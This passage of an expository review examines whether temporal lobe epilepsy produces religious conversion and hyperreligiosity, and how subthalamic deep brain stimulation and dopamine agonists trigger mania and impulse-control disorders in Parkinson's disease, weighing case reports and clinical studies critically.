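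Buying a rosary takes some planning, and she kept up her practice from day to day, so this looks like a desire and not just a religious gesture. People can make religious gestures during a seizure without wanting anything. *Isolated Hyperreligiosity in a Patient with Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* (Garcia-Santibanez and Sarva, 2015) cites a Brazilian study in which four of 530 patients made the sign of the cross during seizures as an automatism, a movement that the person does not intend.

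The woman's attacks were probably seizures, but nobody recorded one. A 24-hour recording of her brain's electrical activity (EEG) showed only abnormal bursts in the right temporal lobe. The drug is another possible cause, because the religious attacks began after she started taking it, and drugs of this type can affect mood. But after surgeons had removed most of the accessible tumor, she took the same dose and no longer had the attacks, so the drug alone was not enough to cause them.

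Other patients have seen angels or saints during a seizure, heard a divine voice, or felt an indescribable peace. These experiences usually last seconds or minutes. The seizures don't always start in the temporal lobe. *The Ictal Guardian Angel* (Kellogg and Wong, 2014) describes a patient who saw a guardian angel during seizures that began in the right parietal lobe, above and behind the temporal lobe.

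### A mission after a seizure

Arzy and Schurr (2016), in *God has sent me to you*, happened to record the beginning of a religious delusion. Their patient was a 45-year-old factory worker who had had seizures since he was seven. He was an Orthodox Jew who practiced the usual rituals but had no deep religious feelings. The hospital had reduced his medication and was recording his brain activity continuously. Eight hours after his last seizure, he froze in bed and stared at the ceiling for several minutes. He later said he had felt God approaching. He began to chant prayers, put on his skullcap, and shouted to God by name. Then he pulled off the electrodes and went around the department looking for followers, believing God had ordered him to bring redemption to the people of Israel. He had no plan, but he was sure God would tell him what to do. His doctors diagnosed postictal psychosis and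 gave him the antipsychotic olanzapine. The delusion ended within several hours.

Arzy and Schurr compared 35 seconds of recording from the start of the episode, when the man was still lying quietly, with 35 seconds from before it. One pattern of activity, at 30 to 40 cycles per second, was present for an average of 180 milliseconds of each second during the episode, compared with 3 milliseconds before it. They traced the pattern to the left prefrontal cortex and found no similar change in twelve healthy people recorded twice. They concluded that the conversion had more to do with frontal control than with the temporal lobe, where the seizure began. A single case is weak evidence for this conclusion. Tense muscles in the face and scalp produce signals in the same range, and a man who believes God is approaching may well be tense. Even if the signal came from his brain, it could be a feature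 of psychosis in general.

Some postictal states have lasting consequences. In a review of epilepsy and religion, Simpkins, Skidmore and colleagues (2008) mention a Japanese woman who was psychotic for a week after a cluster of seizures. During that week she had mystical experiences that led her to become a shaman.

### Devotion between seizures

Dewhurst and Beard's own six patients had temporal lobe epilepsy and had suddenly converted or become fervently religious after seizures. According to Simpkins and colleagues' summary, one patient, an Orthodox Jew, became a Christian, joined a Pentecostal church and later became a Methodist. He walked the streets with a banner warning people to prepare to meet God. He acted on his new faith in different ways and over a long period, so his case is the clearest example here of a lasting new desire.

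According to Simpkins and colleagues, most people who are hyperreligious between seizures never have religious experiences during them. Lasting religiosity therefore cannot usually begin with an overwhelming moment like the atheist's, and a slower process may produce it in the other patients.

Doctors can't always tell which phase a patient is in. Garcia-Santibanez and Sarva treated a 40-year-old man who had been confused for three days. He told the staff that God was with him and he didn't need doctors, tried to convert them to Islam, and refused intravenous medication because he considered it an antireligious poison. His wife said the religious talk began after a convulsion two days before he came to the hospital. He agreed to take his usual tablets, and after three days he was his former self. The two neurologists could not decide whether he had been having a prolonged seizure, recovering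 from one, or suffering from a separate psychosis. He had had similar episodes before when he stopped his medication, so the evidence for a link with epilepsy isn't limited to this episode.

### The Geschwind syndrome

In 1975 the neurologists Waxman and Geschwind described a set of traits they had seen between seizures in people with temporal lobe epilepsy. Such a patient might be intensely religious, write compulsively, often about moral or religious questions, and talk at great length without getting to the point. Many also lost interest in sex. Later authors call this the Geschwind syndrome, or the Gastaut-Geschwind syndrome, because the French neurologist Gastaut had noticed some of the same traits. *Saint Paul, the Apostle, and the Gastaut-Geschwind syndrome* (de Souza, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) explains that Gastaut contrasted these traits with the placidity and hypersexuality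 of Klüver–Bucy syndrome. Diagnoses of historical figures such as Paul prove little, because no one can examine the patient and, as de Souza and colleagues admit, saints without epilepsy often have the same traits.

Normally the amygdala and nearby regions attach strong feelings to only a few things. The contrast suggests that damage stops this process in Klüver–Bucy syndrome, so that nothing in particular matters and the person tries everything, whereas seizures make it overactive, so that too many things matter. Repeated seizures can make the tissue more excitable, an effect called kindling, and may strengthen the connections between the amygdala and the cortex. Abnormal discharges would then continue to add emotion to ordinary perceptions even between seizures. Light falling through a window might feel momentous for no reason the person could name. After months of such moments, someone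 might well start to write everything down, worry about small moral lapses and think constantly about God.

Saver and Rabin made a similar proposal in 1997, the limbic marker hypothesis. The "limbic system" is an older name for the amygdala, the hippocampus and other structures involved in emotion and memory. Saver and Rabin suggested that a seizure there can make an experience feel supremely real and important without changing what the person sees or hears. This would help explain why patients find the experience so hard to put into words.

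Bazarra Castro and colleagues suspect that the uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibers between the temporal lobe and the orbitofrontal cortex, is part of the route. On scans of their patient, they traced 32 percent fewer fibers on the right, where the tumor was, than on the left. But the tumor and the swelling could also have affected the amygdala, the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex itself. It is also unclear why a thinner connection would carry more emotion to the frontal lobe rather than less.

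### A stronger feeling or a new belief

The mechanism explains an emotion, which could lead to a desire in at least two ways. If religion already mattered somewhat to the person, the extra emotion could make it matter more, which would be a gain change. Or the emotion could convince the person that God exists or has chosen him, which would lead to a belief-led want.

The man who went looking for followers fits the second description well. As an observant Jew, he presumably already wanted to do what God commanded, so once he believed God had commanded him to redeem Israel, it made sense to look for people to lead. A stronger interest in religion would explain his chanting but not his search for followers.

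The atheist is a harder case because it is less obvious what older desire her praying served. Perhaps she wanted safety or meaning, as most people do, and came to see prayer as a way to get it. But she had no earlier interest in religion that stronger emotion could have amplified, and her attacks involved a specific idea, that God exists. Both facts make it more likely that her desire to pray came from a new belief than from stronger emotion.

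More direct evidence comes from another of Dewhurst and Beard's patients, a Christian who twice had elation and heavenly visions after seizures. During the second episode he stopped believing that Christ was divine and became an agnostic. His religion followed his belief, whereas he should have become more devout if the elation had simply amplified his interest in religion.

Other observations favor a gain change. Simpkins and colleagues mention patients who become moody and irritable in the hours or days before a seizure, read the Bible continually, and return to normal after it. Their religious interest seems to rise and fall with the state of the brain, and no revelation comes before it. Geschwind syndrome also includes traits other than religiosity. Belief in God might lead someone to pray and even to give up sex, but it would not obviously make them write down trivial details or leave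 them unable to end a conversation. A general increase in emotional significance could cause all of these behaviors.

The patients' upbringing is consistent with both explanations. Five of Dewhurst and Beard's six patients had grown up in religious homes, according to Middleton, an earth scientist who has written on neuroscience and faith. A gain change would need an earlier religious interest to amplify. But a person interpreting a strange feeling will also use the ideas he grew up with, and even the atheist chose a rosary rather than a prayer mat.

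Many seizures begin with sensations called auras. In *Numinous like auras and spirituality in focal seizure patients*, Dolgoff-Kaspar, Croll and colleagues counted as "numinous-like" any aura that suggests another reality, such as the feeling of leaving one's body or of time slowing down. In the full study, *Numinous-like auras and spirituality in persons with partial seizures*, people who often had such auras reported more spiritual experiences and more belief in the paranormal than people who rarely had them, but they were no more religious on traditional measures. Strange experiences thus do not make people religious in the ordinary sense unless they interpret them religiously. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already believe in the paranormal may be more ready to report leaving their bodies.

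Clinicians could test the two explanations more directly than anyone has so far. They could ask relatives whether the patient has also become more absorbed in other things, such as politics or an old hobby, as would be expected if gain had increased. They could also explain to the patient that a seizure produced the feeling of certainty. If the desire depends on a belief, it should weaken once the patient accepts this explanation, whereas a desire caused by increased gain should persist. However, a patient may accept the explanation and still believe that God works through seizures, so a desire that persists could still depend on a belief.

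### What treatment does to the religiosity

Treating the epilepsy is another test, because a gain change should reverse when the abnormal discharges stop. However, a belief can outlast the experience that produced it.

The short episodes usually end with treatment, as they did in the man who looked for followers and the man who refused his medication, but this is weak evidence that treatment ended them, since postictal states also pass on their own. After surgery, the atheist no longer had attacks of certainty or déjà vu, but she kept her new faith and still prayed every day. Bazarra Castro and colleagues describe her later belief as calmer and more reasoned. Their paper is inconsistent about when the seizures stopped, since one passage describes them resolving spontaneously before it mentions the operation. The operation may therefore have done less than it seems to have done. Either way,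 her faith outlasted the seizures, as we would expect if her new desire came from her belief.

Learning could explain the same result. Once or twice a day she felt safe and exalted, often while praying, and under the prediction-error rule each of these moments during prayer would have raised the value of prayer. After the seizures stopped, that value would fade slowly as she went on praying without the exaltation, unless ordinary rewards such as comfort or company took its place. A belief would not fade for this reason. A visit several years after the operation could help distinguish a belief from a learned value, but Bazarra Castro and colleagues do not state how long they followed her.

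Surgery had different effects on the religiosity of two other people whom Simpkins and colleagues mention. One man used to preach to those around him and interrupt group activities to pray. After surgeons removed part of his right temporal lobe, he had no more seizures and no more religious thoughts. One of Dewhurst and Beard's patients also stopped having seizures after an operation on the left temporal lobe, but remained interested in religion. Two patients who differ in many other ways are not enough to show that religiosity depends on the right side of the brain. The first man's loss of religious thoughts fits a gain change, because the operation removed tissue that may have been adding the emotion. It also fits the old French explanation, since a man without seizures has less need of consolation.

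In other patients, the religiosity grows. *Religious conversion in an older male with longstanding epilepsy* describes a 75-year-old man who had converted 15 years earlier. His thinking and behavior then slowly declined, and he developed increasingly severe religious delusions. He had also lost tissue in several parts of his brain, so epilepsy was at most one of several causes.

### Is there a specific syndrome?

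All of this assumes that temporal lobe epilepsy makes people more religious than other illnesses do. Bear and Fedio tried to show this in 1977 with a questionnaire on 18 traits, including religiosity, compulsive writing and a sense of personal destiny. Each patient and someone who knew the patient well completed it. People with temporal lobe epilepsy had a different profile from healthy people and from people with neuromuscular disorders. Because the neuromuscular patients were also chronically ill, illness and isolation alone could not easily explain the difference between the two patient groups.

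But Bear and Fedio had not included people with other kinds of epilepsy or with psychiatric disorders. Mungas argued in 1982 that the questionnaire measured general psychiatric disturbance, not a syndrome specific to temporal lobe epilepsy. A follow-up study that year did include people with other epilepsies, and those with temporal lobe epilepsy again scored higher. Shetty and Trimble later reviewed 16 studies that used the questionnaire. It correctly identified the temporal lobe epilepsy group in seven of the ten studies that involved the condition. Simpkins and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire reliably separates people with epilepsy from healthy people but not consistently from psychiatric patients, which supports Mungas's objection.

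Tucker and colleagues found no sign of the syndrome in 1987. They compared 76 people whose seizures began in one temporal lobe with people who had generalized epilepsy, in which seizures involve both sides of the brain from the start, and people who had seizure-like attacks of psychological origin. Religiosity did not differ between the groups, or between patients with left-sided and right-sided seizures. Their comparison groups were better than Bear and Fedio's, but they used the MMPI, a general personality questionnaire that is not very sensitive to hyperreligiosity, so they could have missed a real difference.

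Trimble and Freeman instead recruited people by how religious they were. They compared 28 religious patients with temporal lobe epilepsy, 22 patients with the same disease but no religious interest, and 30 churchgoers without epilepsy. The religious patients scored higher than both other groups on almost all of Bear and Fedio's traits and reported more mystical experiences. Their religion therefore seems to differ from that of ordinary churchgoers, and it comes with other traits, as Geschwind proposed. But the study cannot show that epilepsy makes people religious, because the researchers chose the patients for their religiosity. We would also expect high scores on nearly every trait if the questionnaire measured general disturbance.

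If the traits form a true syndrome, they should also occur together when other diseases damage the temporal lobes. *Behavioural subphenotypes and their anatomic correlates in neurodegenerative disease* (Roy, Datta and colleagues, 2023) analyzed questionnaires on 281 people, most of whom had a dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The behaviors that tended to occur together formed seven groups, one of which partly resembled the Geschwind syndrome. This group combined compulsive writing with compulsive puzzles and card games. Dogmatism was only moderately related to it, and loss of interest in sex was hardly related at all. People with more of these behaviors had less tissue in the left amygdala. This fits poorly with a theory in which an overactive amygdala produces the traits, although surviving tissue can become more active.

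Wuerfel and colleagues also found that, among 33 people whose epilepsy had resisted drugs, the more religious ones had a smaller right hippocampus. Garcia-Santibanez and Sarva note that this was not true of the other traits in the syndrome. Amygdala size showed no relation to any of the traits, including religiosity. Religiosity may therefore have a different cause from the other traits. Overall, the evidence supports an association between temporal lobe epilepsy and several personality traits in some patients, but not a single syndrome that distinguishes the disease from psychiatric illness.

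### How rare the striking cases are

In *Spirituality and religion in epilepsy*, Devinsky and Lai (2008) collected surveys of patients whose seizures begin in one part of the brain. Between 0.4 and 3.1 percent of these patients had religious experiences during seizures. Religious experiences followed seizures in 1.3 percent of all people with epilepsy and 2.2 percent of those with temporal lobe epilepsy. Studies agree less about lasting religiosity between seizures.

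These estimates come from very few patients. Ogata and Miyakawa (1998), in *Religious experiences in epileptic patients with a focus on ictus-related episodes*, examined 234 people in Japan and found three (1.3 percent) with religious experiences linked to a seizure. All three were among the eleven patients who had had postictal psychosis, a proportion (27.3 percent) that Ogata and Miyakawa considered high. However, Arzy and Schurr cite studies of psychotic disorders in which between 38 and 91 percent of patients had delusions or hallucinations with religious content. Religious themes may therefore be a feature of psychosis, which epilepsy sometimes causes, rather than of epilepsy itself.

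Reported rates also depend on how researchers ask. Devinsky and Lai found higher rates when researchers used systematic questionnaires than when they waited for patients to volunteer an experience, so some of the low figures are probably underestimates. Broad questions can produce overestimates. Garcia-Santibanez and Sarva cite a study in which about half of 50 people with temporal lobe epilepsy reported an experience of salvation. Many religious people without epilepsy would report the same, so this figure is hard to interpret unless researchers ask a comparison group the same question.

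Waxman and Geschwind counted some patients as deeply religious even though they rejected religion. One thought the clergy were not devout enough, and another feared that God would strike him dead if he entered a church. A questionnaire about churchgoing would miss these people, which is a reason to include them. But if both devotion and hostility to religion count as hyperreligiosity, it is hard to find a patient who could disprove the theory.

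Specialist clinics inflate the apparent link further, because they treat the people with the most severe epilepsy and the most psychiatric complications, and their doctors write about the patients who surprised them. The British Psychological Society's *Neuroscience for the soul* criticizes a much-cited series by Slater and Beard because the two doctors had picked out unusual cases from their routine practice. In that series, the patients who reported religious experiences were no more likely than the others to have temporal lobe epilepsy. Three quarters of them had it, as did three quarters of all the patients. The same doubt about selection applies to Dewhurst and Beard's six converts, whom the two doctors wrote about because they had converted.

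### Religious change after other brain damage

Studies of brain injuries avoid some of these problems, because a person's religion does not affect whether a bullet or shrapnel hits them. *The neural underpinning of religious beliefs* (Cristofori, Cohen-Zimerman and colleagues, 2022) reviews work on American veterans of the Vietnam War. Between 2008 and 2012, researchers tested 134 men with penetrating head wounds and 35 veterans without them.

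Men with damage to the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobe, reported a closer personal relationship with God than uninjured men did. They also felt more in control of their lives, and the two findings were related. Damage to the same part of the brain can evidently have very different effects. The schoolteacher's tumor displaced the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but there is no sign that he became more religious.

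Damage further up and toward the side of the frontal lobe, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, was associated with more mystical experiences. Cristofori and colleagues suggest that this region normally limits such experiences by checking an odd feeling before the person accepts it. If so, the injury weakened a restraint on an experience or a belief, not on a desire. Men with damage there also had more fundamentalist beliefs, less flexible thinking and less openness. Other researchers have looked for a wider brain network behind fundamentalism.

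Because the wounds were random, the damage plausibly played a causal role, but the men were tested about four decades after the war. The mysticism scale asks whether a person has ever had certain experiences, and some of the men may have had theirs before they were wounded. The records from before the injuries cover intelligence but not religiousness, so researchers cannot check whether any individual became more religious. Penetrating head wounds also often cause epilepsy, so seizures could have contributed in some of the men.

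In *The Spiritual Brain* (2010), Urgesi and colleagues came closer to observing the change itself by giving the same people a personality questionnaire before and after surgery for brain tumors. One scale measured self-transcendence, the tendency to feel part of something larger than oneself. Scores rose after damage to the lower back part of the parietal lobe on either side, close to the area where the guardian-angel seizures began. Because the increase depended on where the damage was, the fear and relief that come with any brain operation cannot easily explain it. But a person can feel more at one with the universe without wanting to pray or join a church, so the higher scores do not show that the patients had acquired a new desire.

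## Mania and impulse-control disorders after deep brain stimulation

Some of the best evidence about how a brain disturbance changes motives comes from people with Parkinson's disease who have electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, because clinicians can change the current within minutes and observe the effects. Stimulation makes patients choose more hastily and makes some of them manic, yet patients who gambled or shopped compulsively before surgery improve afterward more often than they get worse. Most patients also take much less dopamine medication after surgery, so it is easy to confuse the effects of stimulation with those of the lower dose.

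### How the subthalamic nucleus delays action

The subthalamic nucleus receives signals from the frontal cortex along a direct, very fast route, and its activity tends to inhibit movement. *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence that this activity pauses an action while the cortex is still comparing options.

Psychologists often describe such a comparison with a simple model. Evidence for one option over the other builds up, with random fluctuations, and the person acts once it favors either option by a certain amount, the threshold. Let v be the average rate at which evidence for the better option builds up, and let a be the threshold. If the fluctuations have a variance of 1 per second, the probability of choosing the worse option is

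1 / (1 + e^(2va))

With v and a both equal to 1, the person chooses wrongly 12 percent of the time. When the two options are nearly equally good, v is lower. If v falls to 0.5 and the threshold, a, stays the same, errors rise to 27 percent. Doubling the threshold brings errors back down to 12 percent but lengthens the average decision from 0.9 seconds to about 3.

The model helps distinguish release from a change of gain. In a choice between rewards, the drift rate, v, depends on how much more attractive one option is than the other, so a change of gain would alter v. A weaker pause instead lowers the decision threshold, a, so the person acts on an impulse he would previously have overruled a second later, even though nothing attracts him more than before.

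*Hold your horses* (Frank, Samanta and colleagues, 2007) tested whether stimulation weakens the pause before a difficult choice. Patients first learned by trial and error which symbol in each of several pairs was more often correct. In the easiest pair, one symbol was correct 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. The researchers then recombined the symbols, so that patients sometimes had to choose between an 80-percent symbol and a 70-percent one. People normally slow down for this kind of choice, which involves a lot of conflict because both symbols have usually been right. Patients with the stimulator on sped up instead. Dopamine medication did not affect this haste, but it made patients worse at learning from bad outcomes.

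When clinicians switch a stimulator off for comparison, the patient's stiffness and tremor return, and these could affect the results. Later researchers avoided this problem by stimulating in short bursts, so that at any given moment within a trial, about half the trials had stimulation. In one such experiment that Herz and colleagues review, patients judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. Normally they raised their threshold for deciding when the dots were hard to read. Stimulation prevented this only if it arrived between 400 and 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared. A general change in the patients' condition could not produce an effect confined to that tenth of a second, so this is strong evidence that the nucleus itself helps to delay the choice.

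The haste mainly affects quick responses. In another task, in which a misleading cue tempts people to press the wrong button, two of three studies found that stimulation increased errors among the fastest responses but not among slower ones. The third found a similar difference that was not statistically significant. Outside the laboratory, a patient with poor balance might get up from a chair too quickly, acting without thinking but not out of a new desire.

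### Current in the lower, inner part

Some patients become euphoric after deep brain stimulation, and haste alone does not explain this. *Mania* is a state of abnormally elevated or irritable mood in which a person is restless, sleeps little and pursues goals rashly. *Hypomania* is a milder form. Researchers suspect that both occur when current reaches the lower, inner (ventromedial) part of the subthalamic nucleus.

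The stimulation does not have to spread far. In *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined patients in whom the electrode passed through about 5 millimeters of the subthalamic nucleus. Each contact was 1.5 millimeters long, with half a millimeter between contacts, so moving the stimulation down by one contact shifted it 2 millimeters, more than a third of that distance.

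Accolla (2016) found that the lower part of the nucleus connects mainly with the inner temporal lobe, including the amygdala and hippocampus, whereas the region surgeons aim for connects mostly with areas that control movement. Current may also reach fibers that pass beside the nucleus. Coutinho and colleagues mention a scan of another hypomanic patient that pointed to the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway between the nucleus and the brain's reward circuits.

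Experiments on patients support the idea that these connections influence how attractive things seem. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* summarizes work in which Valerie Voon's laboratory briefly stimulated patients through different contacts. High-frequency stimulation through the lower contacts made the patients more willing to take risks. In a separate task, slower stimulation at 10 pulses per second made their emotional responses more positive. The patients had no time to learn that taking risks was rewarding, so a change in gain is the natural explanation.

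Despite these results, nobody can yet point to one spot where stimulation reliably produces mania. Of the 12 mood-raising contacts that Chen and colleagues could locate, only three touched the edge of the emotional part of the nucleus, and four lay outside the nucleus. The theory could still be right, because current spreads beyond the contact and the standard atlas the researchers used may be off by a millimeter for a particular patient.

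### What patients do when their mood rises

Coutinho and colleagues filmed a 73-year-old man who had already had two episodes of impulsive behavior. A month after surgeons implanted his left electrode, clinicians moved its stimulation one contact lower, and at home he felt "hyper" and "dramatic" and acted impulsively. Ten months later, his tremor had worsened, so they added the same lower contact on the left and raised the voltage on the right. He had been calm and had said little, but fifteen minutes after the change he jumped up on meeting his clinician and said, "I was going to trick you!" He clapped loudly, and during a walking test he kicked and went backward. He could not stop laughing, although he denied feeling euphoric. Lower voltages helped in the clinic, but afterwards he grabbed a waitress at a restaurant.

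A local neurologist changed the settings and the man recovered. Two weeks later he came back for the filmed test. After the team added the lower contact on the left, he became ecstatic and began to pace, crouched in a corner, took hold of a female examiner's leg, and later waved his arms like an orchestra conductor. Lowering the voltage on the right did not calm him, but restoring all the original settings did.

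Dopamine medication probably did not cause these episodes. His clinicians had cut his daily dose by 89 percent before the last two episodes, and they filmed the test six hours after he took his morning tablets.

Whether he acquired a new desire is less clear. He grabbed whoever was near, planned nothing and did not pursue the same thing for long. The case is strong evidence that stimulation can change a person's mood and restraint within moments, but weaker evidence that it can create a new desire.

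Chen and colleagues describe 22 more patients. A month after surgery, and at least 12 hours after each patient's last dose of dopamine medication, they tested every contact in turn, raising the voltage in small steps to at most 3.5 volts. Any rise in mood came within a minute. Mood returned to normal soon after they switched the stimulator off, but the improvement in movement lasted longer, so the patients were not simply happy to be moving freely again.

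Fifteen of the 22 only smiled, laughed or felt elated. Among the other seven, one woman stood up and rushed to walk, and another talked compulsively and sang. One man invited his doctors to a meal and showed them his collection of ancient coins, and another showed off his stock-trading records and demonstrated how he could run upstairs. These two men were evidently already interested in coins and stocks, and the current seems to have made those interests more urgent. The coin collector had had an impulse-control disorder before surgery, and he reacted at only half a volt, the lowest threshold in the group.

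Only three of the 22 mentioned an inner urge to act. But most did not realize that they were behaving unusually, so others may have felt an urge without mentioning it.

### How often mania occurs and how doctors end it

Mood rose in 22 of the 70 patients (31 percent) whom Chen and colleagues assessed. The doctors were testing contacts and voltages that they might never use for treatment, and each episode ended when they switched the current off, so this percentage is not the risk of becoming manic in everyday life.

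Prange, Lin and colleagues (2022) give a better estimate in *Mania induced by STN-DBS*. They followed 111 consecutive patients for a year after surgery, and 18 (16 percent) became manic, just above the range Coutinho and colleagues give for elevated mood. Seventeen of the 18 were men. In 15 of the 18, the doctors traced the mania to stimulation of the lower, emotional part of the subthalamic nucleus.

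The mania ended after doctors moved the stimulation to the part concerned with movement. They also reduced or stopped dopamine agonists, a group of Parkinson's drugs, and gave 12 patients a low dose of the antipsychotic clozapine, so moving the stimulation may not fully explain why the mania ended. A year after surgery, these patients were doing about as well as the others, in movement and in other respects. Doctors can therefore usually end the mania without stopping the stimulation.

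Lellis, Herbas and da Silva (2024), in *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, reviewed eleven studies of psychiatric changes after the operation. Their figure of 45.4 percent for mania or hypomania is the share of studies that mention it (five of eleven), not the share of patients. Those five studies describe only six manic or hypomanic patients. The review is more useful for its account of how each of them recovered.

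One man became manic and psychotic within 24 hours of a change in settings, and improved over three days after his doctors moved the stimulation higher. Another patient's hypomania came under control 48 hours after doctors lowered the frequency from 130 pulses per second to 5. A woman with a history of depression became manic seven days after stimulation began. Her doctors stopped her antidepressant and gave her an antipsychotic, and she recovered without any change to the electrode. Antidepressants can sometimes trigger mania, so the stimulation may have been only part of the cause.

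A 64-year-old man became manic and psychotic after his doctors switched on a lower contact to treat his remaining symptoms. They turned off the stimulator, the suspected cause, but the mania lasted another six weeks, and he needed hospital care, lithium and an antipsychotic. They later reintroduced stimulation gradually, and the mania did not return. Lellis and colleagues suggest that prolonged stimulation had altered the brain circuits. Mania may also sustain itself for a while, for example by keeping a person awake. Under either explanation, a change that persists after stimulation stops is not necessarily something the patient has learned.

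### Gambling, sex and shopping on dopamine drugs

People with Parkinson's disease can develop an *impulse-control disorder*, harmful repeated behavior that they fail to resist, even without an operation. Doctors most suspect the dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, which act directly on the brain's dopamine receptors. The brain converts levodopa, the other main drug, into dopamine.

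The largest survey of the problem, DOMINION, covered 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* explains that the researchers chose patients at random from those with scheduled visits to specialist clinics. They interviewed each one about gambling, sex, buying and binge eating. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported in 2010 that 13.6 percent of the patients had at least one of the four disorders. The rate was 17.1 percent among those who took a dopamine agonist and 6.9 percent among the rest.

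A drug manufacturer supported the survey, but this is not a strong reason to doubt the association, because a manufacturer would be unlikely to want this result. The researchers interviewed each patient only once, which is a more serious limitation because they could not observe whether the gambling began after the drug. These disorders were also more common among patients with a family history of gambling problems, which suggests that the drug affects some people much more than others.

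Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use*, followed patients for up to five years, starting early in the disease. By the end, almost half had developed an impulse-control disorder. The risk was related to the average dose of agonists and the length of treatment, but not to levodopa. Patients whose doctors had cut the agonist dose, even by more than half, still had more of these disorders than patients who had never taken an agonist. Among those who had stopped, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

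Doctors are most likely to cut the dose of a patient who is already gambling, so the reduced-dose group would include many affected patients even if every one of them were improving. Its result therefore doesn't show that reducing the dose fails to help. The result for patients who stopped the medication is more informative, because the same selection should have made them look worse too.

The share of patients counted as affected also depends on how symptoms are measured. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* (2026) found symptoms in 42 of 90 patients in southern Brazil, with binge eating the most common. That share is more than three times the DOMINION figure, but the researchers used a short screening questionnaire, which also detects people whose behavior does not amount to a disorder.

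### Stimulation compared with medicine alone

If dopamine drugs cause most of these disorders and stimulation lets patients take less of the drugs, the operation should reduce compulsive behavior overall. The best test so far is EARLYSTIM, a randomized trial that assigned 124 people to stimulation plus medicine and 127 to medicine alone. *Behavioural outcomes of subthalamic stimulation and medical therapy versus medical therapy alone* (Lhommee, Wojtecki and colleagues, 2018) reports how the participants' behavior changed over two years.

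| After two years | Stimulation and medicine | Medicine alone |
|---|---|---|
| Daily dose of dopamine drugs | 39% lower | 21% higher |
| Score for behavior linked to excess dopamine | 1.26 points lower | 1.12 points higher |
| Patients who started antipsychotics | 1 | 9 |
| Patients who stopped antidepressants | 12 | 4 |

The score in the second row comes from an interview scale that covers gambling, compulsive shopping, hypersexuality and similar behavior. It moved in opposite directions in the two groups. The patients did not choose their own treatment, so differences in their earlier history are unlikely to explain this. Apathy and depression changed about equally in both groups, so a general loss of interest alone does not explain why the patients with electrodes became less compulsive.

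However, everyone knew who had an electrode, which could have influenced how patients described themselves and how doctors rated them. The antipsychotic prescriptions are harder to explain this way, since doctors need a fairly serious reason to prescribe these drugs. The operation also changed both the brain stimulation and the drug dose, so the results cannot show which made the difference.

Other research suggests that medication dose matters. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, a 2026 review, describes a study that followed surgical and nonsurgical patients for 12 months. Impulse-control symptoms fell soon after surgery, and lower medication doses largely explained the fall. By the end of the study, the two groups no longer differed significantly. By contrast, the groups in EARLYSTIM still differed after two years, but the doses of the patients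 without electrodes rose substantially in that trial, which would have maintained the difference.

Compulsive behavior can also decline without brain stimulation. In *Subcutaneous Apomorphine Infusion Initiation Is Associated with Impulse Control Disorder Attenuation*, Desjardins, Dias Bastos and colleagues (2025) report that impulse-control disorders eased in French patients with advanced Parkinson's disease who began continuous apomorphine infusions under the skin. Apomorphine is a dopamine agonist, so the type of drug cannot be the only factor. Perhaps a steady supply causes fewer problems than the peaks that follow each tablet, or perhaps the infusion allowed doctors to reduce other agonists. It is hard to choose between these explanations without a randomized comparison.

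### Why the same operation can start a disorder or end it

In *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, Scherrer, Smith and colleagues (2020) conclude that impulse-control disorders become less common after surgery in most studies that compare patients before and after. Some patients, however, develop one for the first time after surgery.

Both effects can occur in the same person. *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions* (2025) summarizes an early report by Ardouin and colleagues on six patients whose compulsive gambling eventually stopped after the operation. In the meantime, two of them became manic and gambled more than before, and three had temporary relapses with depression. Bandini and colleagues described two other patients who stopped gambling within one or two months, while doctors also sharply reduced their dopamine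 drugs.

The lower dose explains why the gambling eventually ended, and stimulation of the emotional part of the nucleus is the most likely reason it first got worse in the two manic patients. If clinicians turn the current up before they lower the medication, both may increase the patient's motivation for a time. The 2026 review attributes most new cases after surgery either to a misplaced electrode or to too small a reduction in the drugs, especially the agonists. In a few patients, gambling began or worsened even though their doctors had reduced the agonists, so the current probably played a larger part for them.

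A patient's history may determine which behavior appears. Someone who has spent years in casinos knows where to find them, has friends there, and responds to the lights and sounds. A general increase in motivation would probably lead him back to the slot machines. The same increase might lead a coin collector to show his coins to more people.

It is uncertain whether patients' history also determines who becomes manic. Coutinho and colleagues list earlier impulse-control disorders, use of dopamine agonists, and a personal or family history of bipolar disorder among the risk factors. But Prange and colleagues found no risk factor from before surgery, and Chen and colleagues found no relation between elevated mood and patients' earlier psychiatric symptoms. These last two studies had only 18 and 22 affected patients, respectively, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

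Doctors cannot solve the problem by withdrawing all dopamine medication. *Mood Effects After Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (2019) warns that patients may then become apathetic, stop enjoying things, and sometimes become depressed. Parkinson's disease also destroys some of the dopamine cells that support motivation, and the drugs had been making up for the loss. When the drugs are stopped, interest in many things can decline together, as we would expect if the drugs had been strengthening motivation in general. If their only effect had been to make patients learn to gamble, stopping them should leave other interests unchanged.

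### Release or a change of gain

The haste that stimulation causes is the clearest example of release in these patients, because they act sooner but show little sign of valuing things differently. In *No Effect of Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation on Intertemporal Decision-Making*, Seinstra, Wojtecki and colleagues (2016) found that stimulation had no effect on whether 40 patients preferred a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. *In Parkinson's disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* (2024) reports a similar result in 20 patients. Stimulation and medication together made it harder for them to hold back a response, but neither changed their preferences between sooner and later rewards.

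The 20 patients also had to decide which of two jars a series of beads came from, and could ask for more beads before answering. Stimulation did not change how many beads they saw before answering, although a lower threshold should have reduced the number. Either the haste is limited to choices that people make in a second or two, or 20 patients were too few to detect it in slower ones.

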